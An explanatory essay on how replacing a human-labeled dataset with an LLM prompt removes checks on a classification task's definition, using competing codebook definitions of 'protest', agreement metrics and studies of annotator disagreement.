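# What is lost when a prompt replaces a labeled dataset as a check on the task definition

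## Defining a labeling task by dataset and by prompt

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance. For example, a mail filter separates spam from ordinary mail, and a political scientist marks the articles in a newspaper archive that report a protest. For decades, the usual way to automate this work was supervised learning, in which people labeled a few thousand texts by hand and a program, the classifier, learned from those examples how to label the rest. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can now do the same job from a written instruction, with no labeled examples.

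Whether a labeling task is defined by a dataset or by a prompt, somebody has to decide what belongs in each category. The written statement of that decision is the task definition, which may be as long as a book or as short as half a line. The older, dataset-based approach included three specification checks, which are steps that can show that a task definition leaves cases open or contradicts itself. People wrote guidelines for the labelers, compared the labels that different labelers gave to the same text, and studied the classifier's errors on texts set aside for testing. Someone who labels with a prompt can skip all three checks and still get a label for every text. What is lost depends on what each check could detect, which is easiest to see with one example, the question "Does this news article report a protest?"

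### The dataset workflow

Suppose researchers suspect that large, peaceful protests cost a government votes, and they have a news archive to search for such protests. They start with a codebook, a document that defines each category with examples and rules for what to include and exclude. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives a format in which each entry has a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what falls inside and outside the category, and optional sample texts with explanations. One of the paper's examples comes from a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. Its entry for "riot" covers violent clashes between sizeable groups, but in general neither group may be a state force, a restriction that the word alone doesn't suggest. A mob that beats police officers during a raid on a gambling den therefore goes under "violent political demonstration" instead.

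The team then runs a pilot in which two or more annotators, the people who apply the definition, independently label the same small batch of articles. The team compares the results, and the annotators ask questions. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, list some typical ones: whether labor strikes count, how many people must be present, and whether violence by the protesters rules an event out. The team decides, writes the decision into the codebook and runs another pilot. Halterman and Keith believe that this exchange forces researchers to be clear, but that claim needs separate evidence.

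Once the annotators agree well enough, they label in bulk. Their labels become the reference labels (many authors say "gold labels"), against which the team will score the classifier. The team then splits the labeled articles at random into three parts. The largest part trains the classifier. The team uses the second, the development set, to compare versions and examine mistakes. It leaves the third, the held-out test set, untouched until the end, because a score on texts that have already guided the design would overstate the classifier's performance. For the Pakistani data, Halterman and Keith used a 70-15-15 split, which gave 20,978 news reports for training, 4,495 for development and 4,496 for the test.

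The classifier is trained on articles and labels, not on the codebook, so it learns the definition only through the annotators' decisions. If the codebook has no rule on strikes, the annotators still have to decide how to label articles about them, perhaps each in a different way, and those decisions can be examined in the data.

This process is slow. In a stylized account of a researcher who relies only on human labels, Halterman and Keith allow a year to win a grant, six months to develop the codebook and six more to label the data. They base the codebook estimate on the CAMEO codebook, described below, which took three to six people about half a year.

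### The prompt workflow

In the second workflow, a researcher writes a prompt and runs it. *CALICO* (2026), which presents an annotation tool of the same name, describes the typical arrangement, in which subject experts write an annotation prompt, supply unlabeled texts, and have the model label them in batches. Halterman and Keith give the shortest version for the running example. Their imaginary "LLM optimist", a doctoral student on a small budget, sends every article in the archive to a model with the words "Classify as protest: yes/no". The result is a prompted classifier, which is given no labeled examples of the task and has the prompt as its entire task definition.

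The student gets a label for every article within hours, but no annotator has asked about strikes. The student has no second set of labels to compare with the first, and no reference labels to score them against.

A prompt can be longer than that. Halterman and Keith pasted the whole Pakistani codebook into theirs, twelve categories and about 1,600 words, so a prompt can contain everything a codebook does. Researchers who use a prompt can also still label by hand. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of the difficulties people report with software-signing tools, drew a sample of 180 reports for hand-coding. It used 100 of them to develop the categories and the instructions, and checked the model against a separate hand-coded set before letting it label the full collection. Halterman and Keith recommend a similar compromise. Their "pragmatist" spends two weeks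 on a written definition, one day labeling a random sample by hand, and ten dollars on the model, then uses the hand labels to correct the model's estimate of how common protests are.

A supervised classifier needs labeled examples, and the annotators who label them need guidelines of some sort. A prompted classifier can run without any of these. A researcher who uses a prompt can still check the task definition, but the workflow does not require it.

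### Four codebooks for one word

A task definition can need checking even when it rests on an ordinary word like "protest." Four well-known projects have had to write down what they mean by the word, and their definitions differ, though most people would say they know a protest when they see one.

The Automatic Content Extraction program (ACE) produced annotated text for developing software that finds events in the news. Its definition, in the Linguistic Data Consortium's (LDC's) *ACE English Event Guidelines* (2005), is 38 words long. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) has researchers around the world who record political violence and demonstrations by hand. Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO) is a scheme behind several datasets that software codes automatically. The version of its codebook quoted here is from 2007 and is on the Parus Analytics website.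 The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) counts political crowds in the United States, and its rules are in its *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "a large number", no figure | three people | none stated | none, by explicit rule |
| Violence by participants | included: riots count | excluded: goes to a separate "Riots" type | included as a subclass | property damage included; events organized mainly to harm people excluded |
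| Labor strikes | included | excluded, unless a demonstration accompanies them | included as a subclass | included until the end of March 2023, excluded since |
| Online protest | no rule, but the event must be in "a public area" | excluded: must be in person | no rule | included |

Suppose an article reports that 400 bus drivers in Ohio stayed home from work to demand higher pay and held no rally. This is a protest under the ACE guidelines, which list strikes, and under CAMEO, which has a separate code for refusing to work. ACLED's researchers would not record it as a protest. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) would have counted it in March 2023 but not in April. It dropped strikes that month because a project at Cornell University was already collecting them and because they had always been "a bit of a stretch" of its idea of a political crowd.

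If two pensioners stand outside a town hall with signs against a new tax, the CAMEO and CCC definitions cover them. ACLED excludes them because it requires at least three people, and ACE excludes them because it requires a large number. A fifth project, described in the *MM codebook*, counts only gatherings of 50 or more people that make a demand of the government.

Halterman and Keith give an example in which the label depends on violence: "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses". Under ACLED's rules, this event falls under "Riots", outside the protest category. The ACE guidelines use a nearly identical sentence, about a rioting crowd that broke windows and overturned cars, to show annotators what they should mark. A CCC coder who found a political claim behind the broken windows would record a "direct action" and never a "riot", a word the project avoids on the ground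 that authorities and opponents use it to discredit protesters.

None of the four definitions is the single correct one. Halterman and Keith insist on this, and it seems right, because each definition suits the purpose of the people who wrote it. So "Does this article report a protest?" has no correct answer until someone says which definition of protest they mean. Even flawless ACE labels would poorly suit the team that studies peaceful protests and votes, because they don't separate riots from marches.

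### Levels of definition

Halterman and Keith sort task definitions into three levels of specificity. The lowest gives only the name of the category, as in "Is this a protest?" Researchers who use it assume that the meaning is self-evident or that the model has learned it from its training texts. Halterman relied on this kind of definition in earlier work with colleagues on communal violence in India, when he had a model decide whether police had failed "to act or not intervene" without stating what counts as intervening.

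A dictionary definition is the next level of detail after the bare name. Halterman and Keith quote one for protest: "a public (often organized) manifestation of dissent". This does little to clarify what counts as a protest. It is unclear whether the bus drivers meet the definition. A newspaper column against the government does meet it, but no protest researcher would want to count one. Dictionary definitions have to be broad because they cover the many ways people use a word.

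The highest level is the stipulative definition, in which someone decides what a word will mean for a particular purpose. ACLED, for example, defines a protest as a public, in-person demonstration of three or more participants who do not engage in violence, "though violence may be used against them". ACLED chose the minimum of three and could have chosen five.

A stipulative definition can still leave cases undecided. ACE's is stipulative, but an annotator can't tell from "a large number" whether a crowd of fifteen qualifies. Checking a definition means checking whether it settles the cases at hand, which can be stated exactly for a fixed collection of texts and a fixed set of labels. A labeling gives one label to every text in the collection, and it satisfies a definition if it breaks none of the definition's written rules. If exactly one labeling satisfies the definition, the definition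 is fully specified for that collection. If two or more do, it is underspecified, because those labelings differ on at least one text and the rules give no reason to prefer one over another. If no labeling satisfies it, the definition is contradictory.

Halterman and Keith compare the four protest codebooks on nine points, including the four in the table above, hunger strikes, civil disobedience and protests against a business. If each point is a yes-or-no question, and for each question the archive contains at least one article whose label depends on that question alone, then a bare "protest: yes/no" permits 2⁹, or 512, different labelings. Each written rule that settles one of the questions halves that number.

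Underspecification also depends on the texts being labeled, so an unchanged definition can become inadequate for newer texts. ACE has no rule for online protest. The omission hardly matters in an archive from the 1990s, where it affects almost no articles, but it matters a good deal in news from 2020.

Carefully written codebooks have both kinds of defect. In CAMEO, code 114, for official complaints, covers "all petition drives", yet the sample sentence for code 140, the general protest code, describes a party collecting signatures to amend the Lithuanian constitution. An annotator who can assign only one code per event must go against either the rule or the example. The problem in ACLED is milder. It defines a protest in terms of people demonstrating "against" a government, a policy or a business, and Halterman and Keith read this as excluding demonstrations in favor of a policy. But ACLED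 also defines demonstrations in general as gatherings of people "advocating for a shared cause", which fits a rally for a policy. Two careful readers could disagree about whether to code such a rally as a protest without either of them misreading the codebook.

### Two kinds of error

A wrong label can have two causes. Suppose the student with the one-line prompt is looking for peaceful protests, and the model labels an article about a riot "protest". Nothing in "Classify as protest: yes/no" excludes riots, so the wrong label follows from a gap in the definition. Halterman and Keith call this a conceptualization error. If the prompt had contained ACLED's full wording, which excludes violence by participants, and the model had still labeled the riot "protest", it would have made an operationalization error by misapplying a clear definition.

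Operationalization and conceptualization errors need different remedies. A better model, or one with more time to reason, will make fewer operationalization errors. It cannot repair a conceptualization error, because the missing information is in the student's head and not in the prompt, so the student has to add a sentence to the prompt. Halterman and Keith show in a simulation that an incomplete codebook biases the results however accurate the model becomes.

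One cannot tell from the label alone which of the two has occurred, so somebody has to read the article alongside the definition. Tai and Li (2026) turn this into a procedure in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. For each recurring mistake, a reviewer takes five to ten texts and first asks whether the written rules give a clear enough basis for any label. If they do, and they support the reference label, the model is at fault. If they support the model's label instead, the human reference label is suspect. Halterman and Keith's scheme excludes this last possibility by design, since they define expert annotators as people who never misapply a definition. That simplification is useful for an argument about definitions, but real annotators do misapply them.

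Calling the label on the riot an error assumes that the student had already decided to exclude riots and only failed to write that down. This is often true, but a researcher who has never considered striking bus drivers has no unwritten rule about strikes, so a label on a strike is neither right nor wrong. Tai and Li make a similar distinction in their procedure. They separate defects that a reviewer can fix by clarifying what the codebook already implies from cases that would need a new substantive rule, which they document and leave alone.

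### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Researchers rarely check every label against the codebook. Instead, they compute scores that compare either a classifier's output with the reference labels or annotators' labels with each other.

The plainest score is accuracy, the share of texts on which the classifier and the reference labels match. It misleads when a category is rare. If 10 articles in 100 report a protest, a program that answers "no" every time is 90% accurate and has found nothing. Researchers therefore look at the category itself. Precision is the share of the articles marked "protest" by the classifier that the reference labels also mark "protest"; it falls with every false alarm. Recall is the share of the protests in the reference labels that the classifier finds, and it falls with every miss. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

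F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 lies between 0 and 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A program that always answers "no" has a recall of zero and, by the usual convention, an F1 of zero.

A comparison of two annotators can measure only their agreement, because neither set of labels is the reference, and raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 articles and each marks 10 as protests, with 5 articles marked by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 90%. If each had marked 10 articles at random, they would still agree on 82% on average, because the chance that both mark a given article is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

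Cohen's kappa, the commonest chance-corrected measure, gives the part of the possible improvement over guessing that the annotators achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects how often the annotators disagreed about protests. Of the 15 articles that at least one of them called a protest, they agreed on only five. If protests had been common, with each annotator marking 50 of the 100 articles and the two still disagreeing on 10, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80, even though raw agreement would still have been 90%.

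Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. For the two annotators above, it is about 0.45. The standard forms of both measures are designed for one label per text. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) points out that when annotators may assign several labels, the standard measures treat a partial overlap as a complete disagreement. This would happen if the first annotator labeled an article about a march that ends in a sit-in as both "march" and "sit-in", and the second labeled it only "march".

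Neither kind of score shows why labels disagree. The ten articles on which the annotators split could be random errors caused by tiredness, or they could be five strikes that only the first annotator counts as protests and five online rallies that only the second does. Kappa would be 0.44 in both cases. F1 depends on which reference labels are used. Suppose 100 articles in an archive count as protest articles under CAMEO's rules, including 30 about strikes without a demonstration and 10 about riots, while only the other 60 count under ACLED's. A classifier that reproduces the CAMEO labels perfectly has an F1 of 1 against those labels. Against ACLED's labels, the same output still has a recall of 1, but precision drops to 0.6 and F1 to 0.75 solely because the definition of a protest has changed.

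### When a codebook is complete

No codebook can foresee every case, so its writers have to decide when to stop adding rules. Halterman and Keith propose two standards for when a codebook is complete enough. The first is that it addresses every aspect that a community of experts considers relevant to membership in the category and that might affect the later analysis. For protests, these aspects would include size, place, violence by the participants and violence against them. The second is that two experts working independently with only the codebook should reach near-perfect agreement.

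The first standard catches omissions but is weak against vagueness, because a phrase like "a large number of people" does address size. The second is stricter. If experts never misapplied a codebook, any disagreement between them would prove that it permits more than one labeling of the texts, and so has a gap. Real experts make mistakes, so their disagreement is only evidence of a gap. Agreement does not prove that there is no gap. Two political scientists from the same department may both leave out strikes without thinking about it, agree perfectly, and never learn that their codebook has no rule on strikes.

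A recent case suggests how much a written codebook can differ from the definition its coders use. Tai and Li discuss a codebook by Hunter that sorts statements about the outcomes of European Council summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame, and plain description. Hunter's own coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that some of the boundaries between categories depended on training and on conventions that were never written down. The independent coders may also have been less skilled, so the text may not explain the whole difference. Still, a prompted classifier is in their position, because it has the written codebook but not the training or the unwritten conventions.

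Often there is no published document either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) aimed to repeat the text classification in a number of political science studies with a language model. Most of the studies had not published the codebooks their annotators used, so the codebooks had to be reconstructed, with a model's help, from the descriptions in the articles. Outsiders cannot apply the second standard to studies like these.

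Both standards assume that every text has one right label once the codebook is fully specified. Halterman and Keith state this assumption openly. They call such tasks positivist and set aside those that are subjective, interpretive or truly ambiguous. Labeling protests fits the assumption fairly well. Whether three people were present is a matter of fact, and a further rule can cover articles that don't give the number.

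Two annotators may understand the definition of "offensive" equally well, read a comment with equal care, and still disagree because one of them belongs to the group it mocks. More rules can make them agree, but the labels may then measure something other than offensiveness. If a codebook counts a comment as offensive whenever it contains a word from a given list, any two annotators will agree almost perfectly, but their labels will record only whether the comment contains a listed word. One could instead ask whether a comment offends a particular group. That question has an answer, but a survey would answer it better than a codebook.

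For such categories, low agreement may reflect real disagreement among people rather than a fault in the writing. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, advise against labeling with language models at all where a concept's validity is contested and disagreement among human experts is meaningful in itself. The two sorts of task are not sharply separated, and a single codebook can contain both. The Crowd Counting Consortium has coders record each event's date and crowd size, and also whether its claims are left-wing, right-wing or neither. Its guidelines call that last entry "a judgment call" and tell coders in doubt to consult the project leaders.

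## Does labeling by people force a clear definition?

The claim that pilot rounds make researchers define their categories comes from Halterman and Keith, who call human annotation a "forcing mechanism". People need detailed instructions before they can label, so a researcher who hires them has to write some. A language model needs none. It can "fail silently", in their phrase, by returning plausible labels for a category that nobody has defined. They make the argument in a few sentences, but it rests on four premises:

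1. People who get a vague definition ask questions about it or disagree over the labels.
2. Their questions and disagreements lead to written rules.
3. A language model that gets the same definition returns plausible labels without objecting.
4. Nothing else in prompting supplies the missing signal.

If all four hold, a researcher who replaces annotators with a prompt removes a check on the task definition. If the first or second fails, the check was weaker to begin with, because people were also labeling from vague definitions without anyone noticing. The evidence on those two comes from annotation projects. The third and fourth concern how models fill gaps in a definition, and whether a reworded prompt, a second model or a few hand-labeled examples can reveal what an annotator's question would have.

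Halterman and Keith's own conclusion is milder. They write that models "can tempt analysts to skip the conceptualization step", which means turning a loose idea into a written definition, and they name three studies that skipped it. Halterman and colleagues (2021) studied police inaction in India. Brandt and colleagues (2024) gave models a document and a list of event labels with no definitions. Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran models on 25 benchmarks from computational social science and left the definitions out of most prompts. These cases show that researchers can publish without giving the model a definition, but not that the same researchers would have written a better one for human annotators. The third study is also a weak example of temptation, because a benchmark comes with labels, and whoever made those labels presumably worked from some definition.

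### From a question to a clause

Suppose a team asks its annotators to mark articles about public, in-person demonstrations by three or more people. An annotator reads about a march where some marchers smashed shop windows, and asks whether violence by protesters rules an event out. The team wants to study peaceful protests, so it says yes and adds to the codebook that participants must not engage in violence. The next batch contains an article about police who beat peaceful marchers, and the annotator asks whether this violence rules the event out too. The team adds that an event still counts if others use violence against the protesters, which gives the codebook the same rule as ACLED's.

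The exchange is imaginary, like Halterman and Keith's sample questions, but it shows what the first two premises require. The second half of ACLED's clause covers a case that few people would think of before finding it in an article. Somebody has to find it, mention it to the codebook's owner, and get the answer added to the text.

*Home Style* (Hunter, 2021), a doctoral thesis on how governments present the European Union to voters at home, contains the codebook on credit and blame after EU summits that Tai and Li later examined. Hunter collected 6,012 statements by 23 leaders. The coders were doctoral students who spoke the leaders' languages, and two of them independently labeled each of 920 statements. They worked in three rounds, and after each one Hunter discussed the results with them and changed the codebook. Their spreadsheet also had a notes column where they could raise anything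 with Hunter.

Discussion among annotators led to written changes here, consistent with the second premise. But Hunter does not list the changes and reports agreement by country rather than by round, so the thesis doesn't show whether the new wording made the coders agree more. The codebook also left some questions to the coders. For example, a leader can praise her own government and the EU in the same paragraph, but the codebook allows only one category per statement. In such cases, coders are instructed to use "personal judgement" to decide which tone dominates.

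### Annotators who cannot ask

Hunter's coders studied at the same university as the researcher. Anonymous crowd workers, whom researchers hire through a website and pay by the item, often have no way to ask the researcher about unclear cases. They see the instructions, a text and a row of buttons, one of which they have to press. A worker who wonders whether striking bus drivers count as protesters picks an answer and moves on. Halterman and Keith fear that a model will do the same.

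Labels from hired coders aren't always good, either. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues compared outsourced coders and several language models with expert annotators on five tasks using Spanish news articles, ranging from picking out names to recognizing subtle political criticism. The models reproduced the experts' labels more accurately than the outsourced coders did, especially on tasks that required understanding context. Low accuracy can come from carelessness as well as from unclear instructions, so the result doesn't directly test the first premise. But it suggests that a researcher who replaces outsourced coders with a model may be giving up a rather poor check.

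Crowd workers who can't contact the researcher can still disagree in their labels. For example, two of three workers might call the article about the bus drivers a protest while the third does not. This helps only if the researcher pays for more than one label per text and looks at the disagreements. A researcher who keeps only the majority label won't learn that the definition has no rule on strikes.

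The first premise is therefore plausible for some arrangements and false for others. Halterman and Keith say that labeling forces a clear definition when expert annotators help write it, and even then they don't treat the effect as certain. In their simulation, experts label 1,000 imaginary texts from a codebook that has no rule on violence, and nobody raises the matter. Halterman and Keith assume this outcome rather than observe it, but in doing so they accept that a team can finish labeling with the gap still there.

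### Rules that stay unwritten

The second premise can fail even when annotators ask good questions, because the answers may never be written into the codebook. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, describe how projects usually train new annotators. The annotators label sample texts that already have reference labels, and the differences show what they have misunderstood. In a follow-up, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) note that such a difference can lead either the annotator to understand the task better or the project to clarify its guidelines. They prefer that the project clarify its guidelines, but correcting the annotator directly is quicker and leaves no written record for outsiders.

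Hunter's coders may have relied on rules that were missing from the codebook. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.78, but independent coders who had only the released text reached about 0.43. Tai and Li read this drop as a sign of unwritten rules.

The drop does not prove that such rules exist. The two groups may have differed in skill, and Hunter's figure is an average over different conditions. For statements not in English, one coder in each pair read the original and the other read an English translation. Alpha ranged from 0.71 for Greece to 0.85 for the United Kingdom. The UK and Ireland, whose leaders' statements needed no translation, had the two highest values, so translation may have lowered the others. Without that effect the drop would be larger, if anything, and even the Greek figure is well above 0.43.

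A more serious doubt is whether the independent coders were people. Tai and Li take the 0.43 from a study by Yang and colleagues. In posts about an earlier version of that study, Yang (2025) describes a comparison between language models' labels and the original labels. Tai and Li's appendix likewise describes a benchmark from the study as a language model scored against the original labels. If the 0.43 is that kind of number, it measures agreement between a model and labels produced by trained people, while the 0.78 measures agreement between two people who had the same training. A model that misapplied clear rules would then lower the 0.43 just as a missing rule would. A cleaner test would be to give the released text to two groups of equally skilled people and train only one group.

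Two rules in Hunter's codebook conflict, which a reader can see without a second set of coders. The first counts credit for future events as credit, so "we will overcome the economic crisis thanks to the EU" is an example of sharing it. The second places statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something under plain description. If a leader says that Europe should now adopt the plan her government has been defending for years, the sentence claims credit under the first rule but is plain description under the second. This conflict was still in the codebook after three rounds of discussion. The coders may have shared a habit for such sentences or disagreed about them, but either way their questions had not produced a rule that an outsider could apply.

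### Giving human guidelines to a model

Another way to test how much of a definition the guidelines contain is to give them to a model that has had none of the annotators' training. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues did this with the NCBI Disease corpus, 793 biomedical abstracts in which human annotators had marked 6,892 mentions of diseases. The task is harder than giving each text one label, because the annotator has to find every mention, mark where it begins and ends, and assign it to one of four categories: a specific disease, a class of diseases, a composite that names several diseases, or a modifier, such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families". Strict scoring counts a mention as correct only if its boundaries and category both match the reference labels.

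The simplest prompt listed the four categories without explaining them. A second prompt added the full human guidelines. For a third, Kim and colleagues imitated the training of a new annotator. GPT-4o labeled five abstracts, a program listed where its labels differed from the reference labels, and GPT-4o explained the differences and revised the guidelines accordingly. In a fourth version, a human expert revised the guidelines with the help of the model's report. The 2026 study repeated the first three steps with newer models, using ten abstracts for the revisions and a separate hundred for the scores.

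| Strict F1 on NCBI Disease | GPT-4o (2025 study) | GPT-5 (2026 study) | Gemini (2026 study) | DeepSeek (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| With the human guidelines | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| After revision by a model | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| After revision by a human expert | 0.58 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Kim and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that the need to train annotators is a sign of deficient guidelines, since people can remember what they learned in training, but a model needs it in writing. Their error analysis shows that GPT-4o lacked the two reference works that determine what counts as a disease in the corpus, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) and Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man. The model tended to skip "tumor", one of the most frequent mentions in the corpus, which denotes a lump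 of tissue but is listed in MeSH as a synonym for a disease. It also had trouble with "adenomatous polyposis coli", a disease heading in MeSH that is better known as the name of a gene. The corpus uses "DM" for myotonic dystrophy, where one would expect "MD", because "MD" was already assigned to muscular dystrophy in MeSH.

These are stipulations, like ACLED's minimum of three participants, and a reader can't work them out from medical knowledge alone. They can also go out of date. Kim and colleagues think experts relabeling the corpus today would probably mark "adenomatous polyposis coli" as a gene. The model's choice was not a medical mistake, even though the reference labels counted it as wrong.

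Other errors had little to do with gaps in the guidelines. In the phrase "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes", GPT-4o marked only the last item, although the guidelines have a category for this construction. The expert's revision scored higher than the model's on modifiers (F1 of 0.51 versus 0.12) but lower on composites (0.07 versus 0.24). A higher total score after a revision therefore does not directly measure how much guidance was missing.

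In the first round of the 2026 study, on the ten abstracts, GPT-5's most frequent error was to leave a class of diseases unmarked, which happened seven times. Many of these mentions were in lists of clinical features, as in a family "with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". Acting as moderator, the model compared the missed mentions with ones it had marked correctly. It then inserted a clause requiring annotators to mark each item in such a list, unless the item is a general word like "symptoms". Afterward, one of the seven errors remained, but the clause also caused new false alarms, including one in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation". As in the ACLED example, a hard case led to a written rule, but here the reference labels, rather than an annotator's question, revealed the gap.

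The original guidelines had left out less than the 2025 scores suggest. Of GPT-5's total gain of 0.30, 0.27 came from the existing human-written guidelines and 0.03 from the revision. The people who wrote those guidelines had evidently written down much of what they knew, which supports the second premise. The gains from revision were small for every model, and Kim and colleagues found them statistically reliable on this corpus only for Gemini, with a borderline result for GPT-5. They also ran each model with less reasoning or none, which lowered Gemini's score from 0.63 to 0.48 and DeepSeek's from 0.55 to 0.29. The guidelines in the prompt were the same, so a large part of what a weaker model gets wrong must come from failing to apply rules that are already there.

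GPT-5 still fell well short of matching the reference labels, and part of the gap may be due to conventions that the annotators followed but the guidelines don't state. Kim and colleagues mention that a classifier trained on the corpus's labels reached an F1 of about 0.92 on the official test set, though they warn that the set-ups are not directly comparable. Such a classifier is trained on the annotators' labels without the guidelines, so its high score is consistent with the labels containing regularities that the guidelines do not.

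### The model as a test of the codebook

Trained coders are poor judges of their own codebook because they remember what its author meant. A model has no such memory, and Tai and Li used one to find the conflict over "must" and "should" in Hunter's codebook. They had Llama 3.3 label 172 statements with the whole codebook in the prompt. It labeled 70 of them as plain description, but 29 of those had a different reference label. When Tai and Li read a few of the 29 alongside the rules, they saw that two instructions conflicted. They added two sentences that make the category depend on whether the statement credits a specific actor, not on whether it concerns the future. On 321 new statements, F1 for credit sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653, while F1 for description fell from 0.623 to 0.605.

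In this case, the model's errors exposed a defect that three rounds with trained people had left in place. But a model is not simply a stricter reader, because where the rules are thin it can fall back on the meanings of "credit" or "disease" it learned in training. This can hide a gap in the rules if the learned meaning happens to match what the author intended, and it can also make a sound rule look faulty.

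A second repair by Tai and Li dealt with statements that credit both the speaker's government and the EU for the same result, the kind of case that Hunter had left to personal judgement. Another model, Gemma 4, had trouble with these statements, so Tai and Li wrote a rule that assigns them to credit sharing. Gemma's F1 for credit sharing rose by 0.044, but Llama's fell by 0.029, and Llama's F1 for credit claiming fell by 0.054. If a missing rule had been the only problem, both models should have improved, so part of the repair seems to have suited Gemma in particular. Tai and Li accept that a better score shows only that a given model now reproduces the reference labels more closely. They consider it a stronger test to have independent human coders work from the old and new versions of the text.

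A person in that position can also write in the notes column that two rules conflict. Llama returned a label for every statement without any note of the conflict, which was discovered only because Hunter's coders had labeled the same statements first. The student with the one-line prompt would see nothing marking the articles about striking bus drivers as doubtful.

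## What disagreement between human annotators reveals

If the student had asked two friends to label the same archive, they might have disagreed about whether the articles on striking bus drivers described protests, which would have drawn attention to those articles. A disagreement like this can come from a careless label, an unclear article, a gap in the definition or a difference in how the two friends see the world. The two labels alone don't show which of these caused it. The researcher has to find out, because only a gap in the definition calls for a new rule in the codebook.

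### Four reasons to disagree

The simplest reason annotators disagree is that one of them slips, for example by skimming an article about a march of 5,000 people and pressing "no". To find slips, a researcher can ask annotators to label the same texts again some weeks later, without showing them their earlier labels. Someone who had only skimmed the article will usually correct the label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Not all of this is carelessness, since an annotator who has no rule on strikes may call them protests in March and not in May. Changed labels are probably slips if they are scattered over the archive, but if they cluster on strikes, the codebook probably lacks a rule.

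Some texts leave out facts needed to apply the definition. "Hundreds gathered outside the ministry on Friday" could describe a protest or a queue for passports, and annotators couldn't tell which even with a perfectly clear definition of protest. "Send them all back" is a hateful reply in a thread about refugees and a sensible one in a thread about faulty phones. Researchers can test for this kind of ambiguity by adding context, such as the rest of the article or thread, and asking for new labels. If the annotators now agree, the definition can stay as it is.

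More context won't help with the bus drivers. An article can state how many drivers stayed home, where and why, and annotators will still disagree if the codebook has no rule on strikes. To test for a gap in the definition, the researcher adds the missing rule and has annotators label the texts again, preferably people who took no part in discussing it. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) separates gaps in the guidelines from cases that are merely difficult. A sufficiently expert annotator can handle a difficult case, but even an expert won't know how to label one the guidelines don't cover.

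Annotators can also disagree because their values and experience differ, as when one of them belongs to the group that a comment mocks. Comparing groups of annotators tests for this. If members of a religious minority and outsiders label the same jokes about how the minority dresses, and the two groups differ consistently, carelessness does not explain the disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which annotators' racial and political attitudes correlated with how toxic they found a text, including texts in African American English.

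A comparison of groups can miss a real difference if the researcher recorded the wrong groups. Comparing men with women, for example, won't reveal a division between strict and permissive people of both sexes. Demographic attributes don't consistently explain disagreement in less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. Even for judgments of offensiveness, one study in the survey found that annotators' moral values mattered more than their geographic or cultural background.

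Adding a rule is the least conclusive of these tests because a rule can end almost any disagreement. If annotators must answer "no" whenever an article doesn't state the purpose of a gathering, they will agree about the crowd outside the ministry, even though the problem was in the article rather than the definition. If jokes never count as hateful, they will agree about the jokes too, but only because the offended annotators have stopped reporting what they think. It therefore makes sense to try relabeling, adding context and comparing groups before changing the codebook.

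### From noise to signal

Researchers who built datasets long treated most disagreement as noise and removed it by majority vote. This works well for careless errors, because if annotators err rarely and independently, two out of three will seldom make the same mistake on the same text.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) attacked the assumption that every text has one correct label, calling it an "antiquated ideal of truth". They proposed collecting labels for the same sentence from many people and treating the spread as a measure of the range of reasonable interpretations, which they called crowd truth. They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. That goes too far for a task like labeling protests, since whether three people stood outside a town hall doesn't depend on whether annotators agree. But one can accept their advice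 to keep the spread of labels without accepting their theory of truth.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement between annotators is noise. They drew 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale for how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. For example, if a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is almost certainly outside, but her hair could be any color. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

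If people disagree about a pair only because of noise, their ratings should form a single hump around the true answer, whereas two different understandings of the pair should produce two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have several if the ratings supported them. They then compared how well the models predicted the held-back ratings. For most pairs there was no difference, but where there was, the model with several humps nearly always did better, which means the same division of opinion reappeared in the held-back ratings. The disagreements also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski varied the amount of context.

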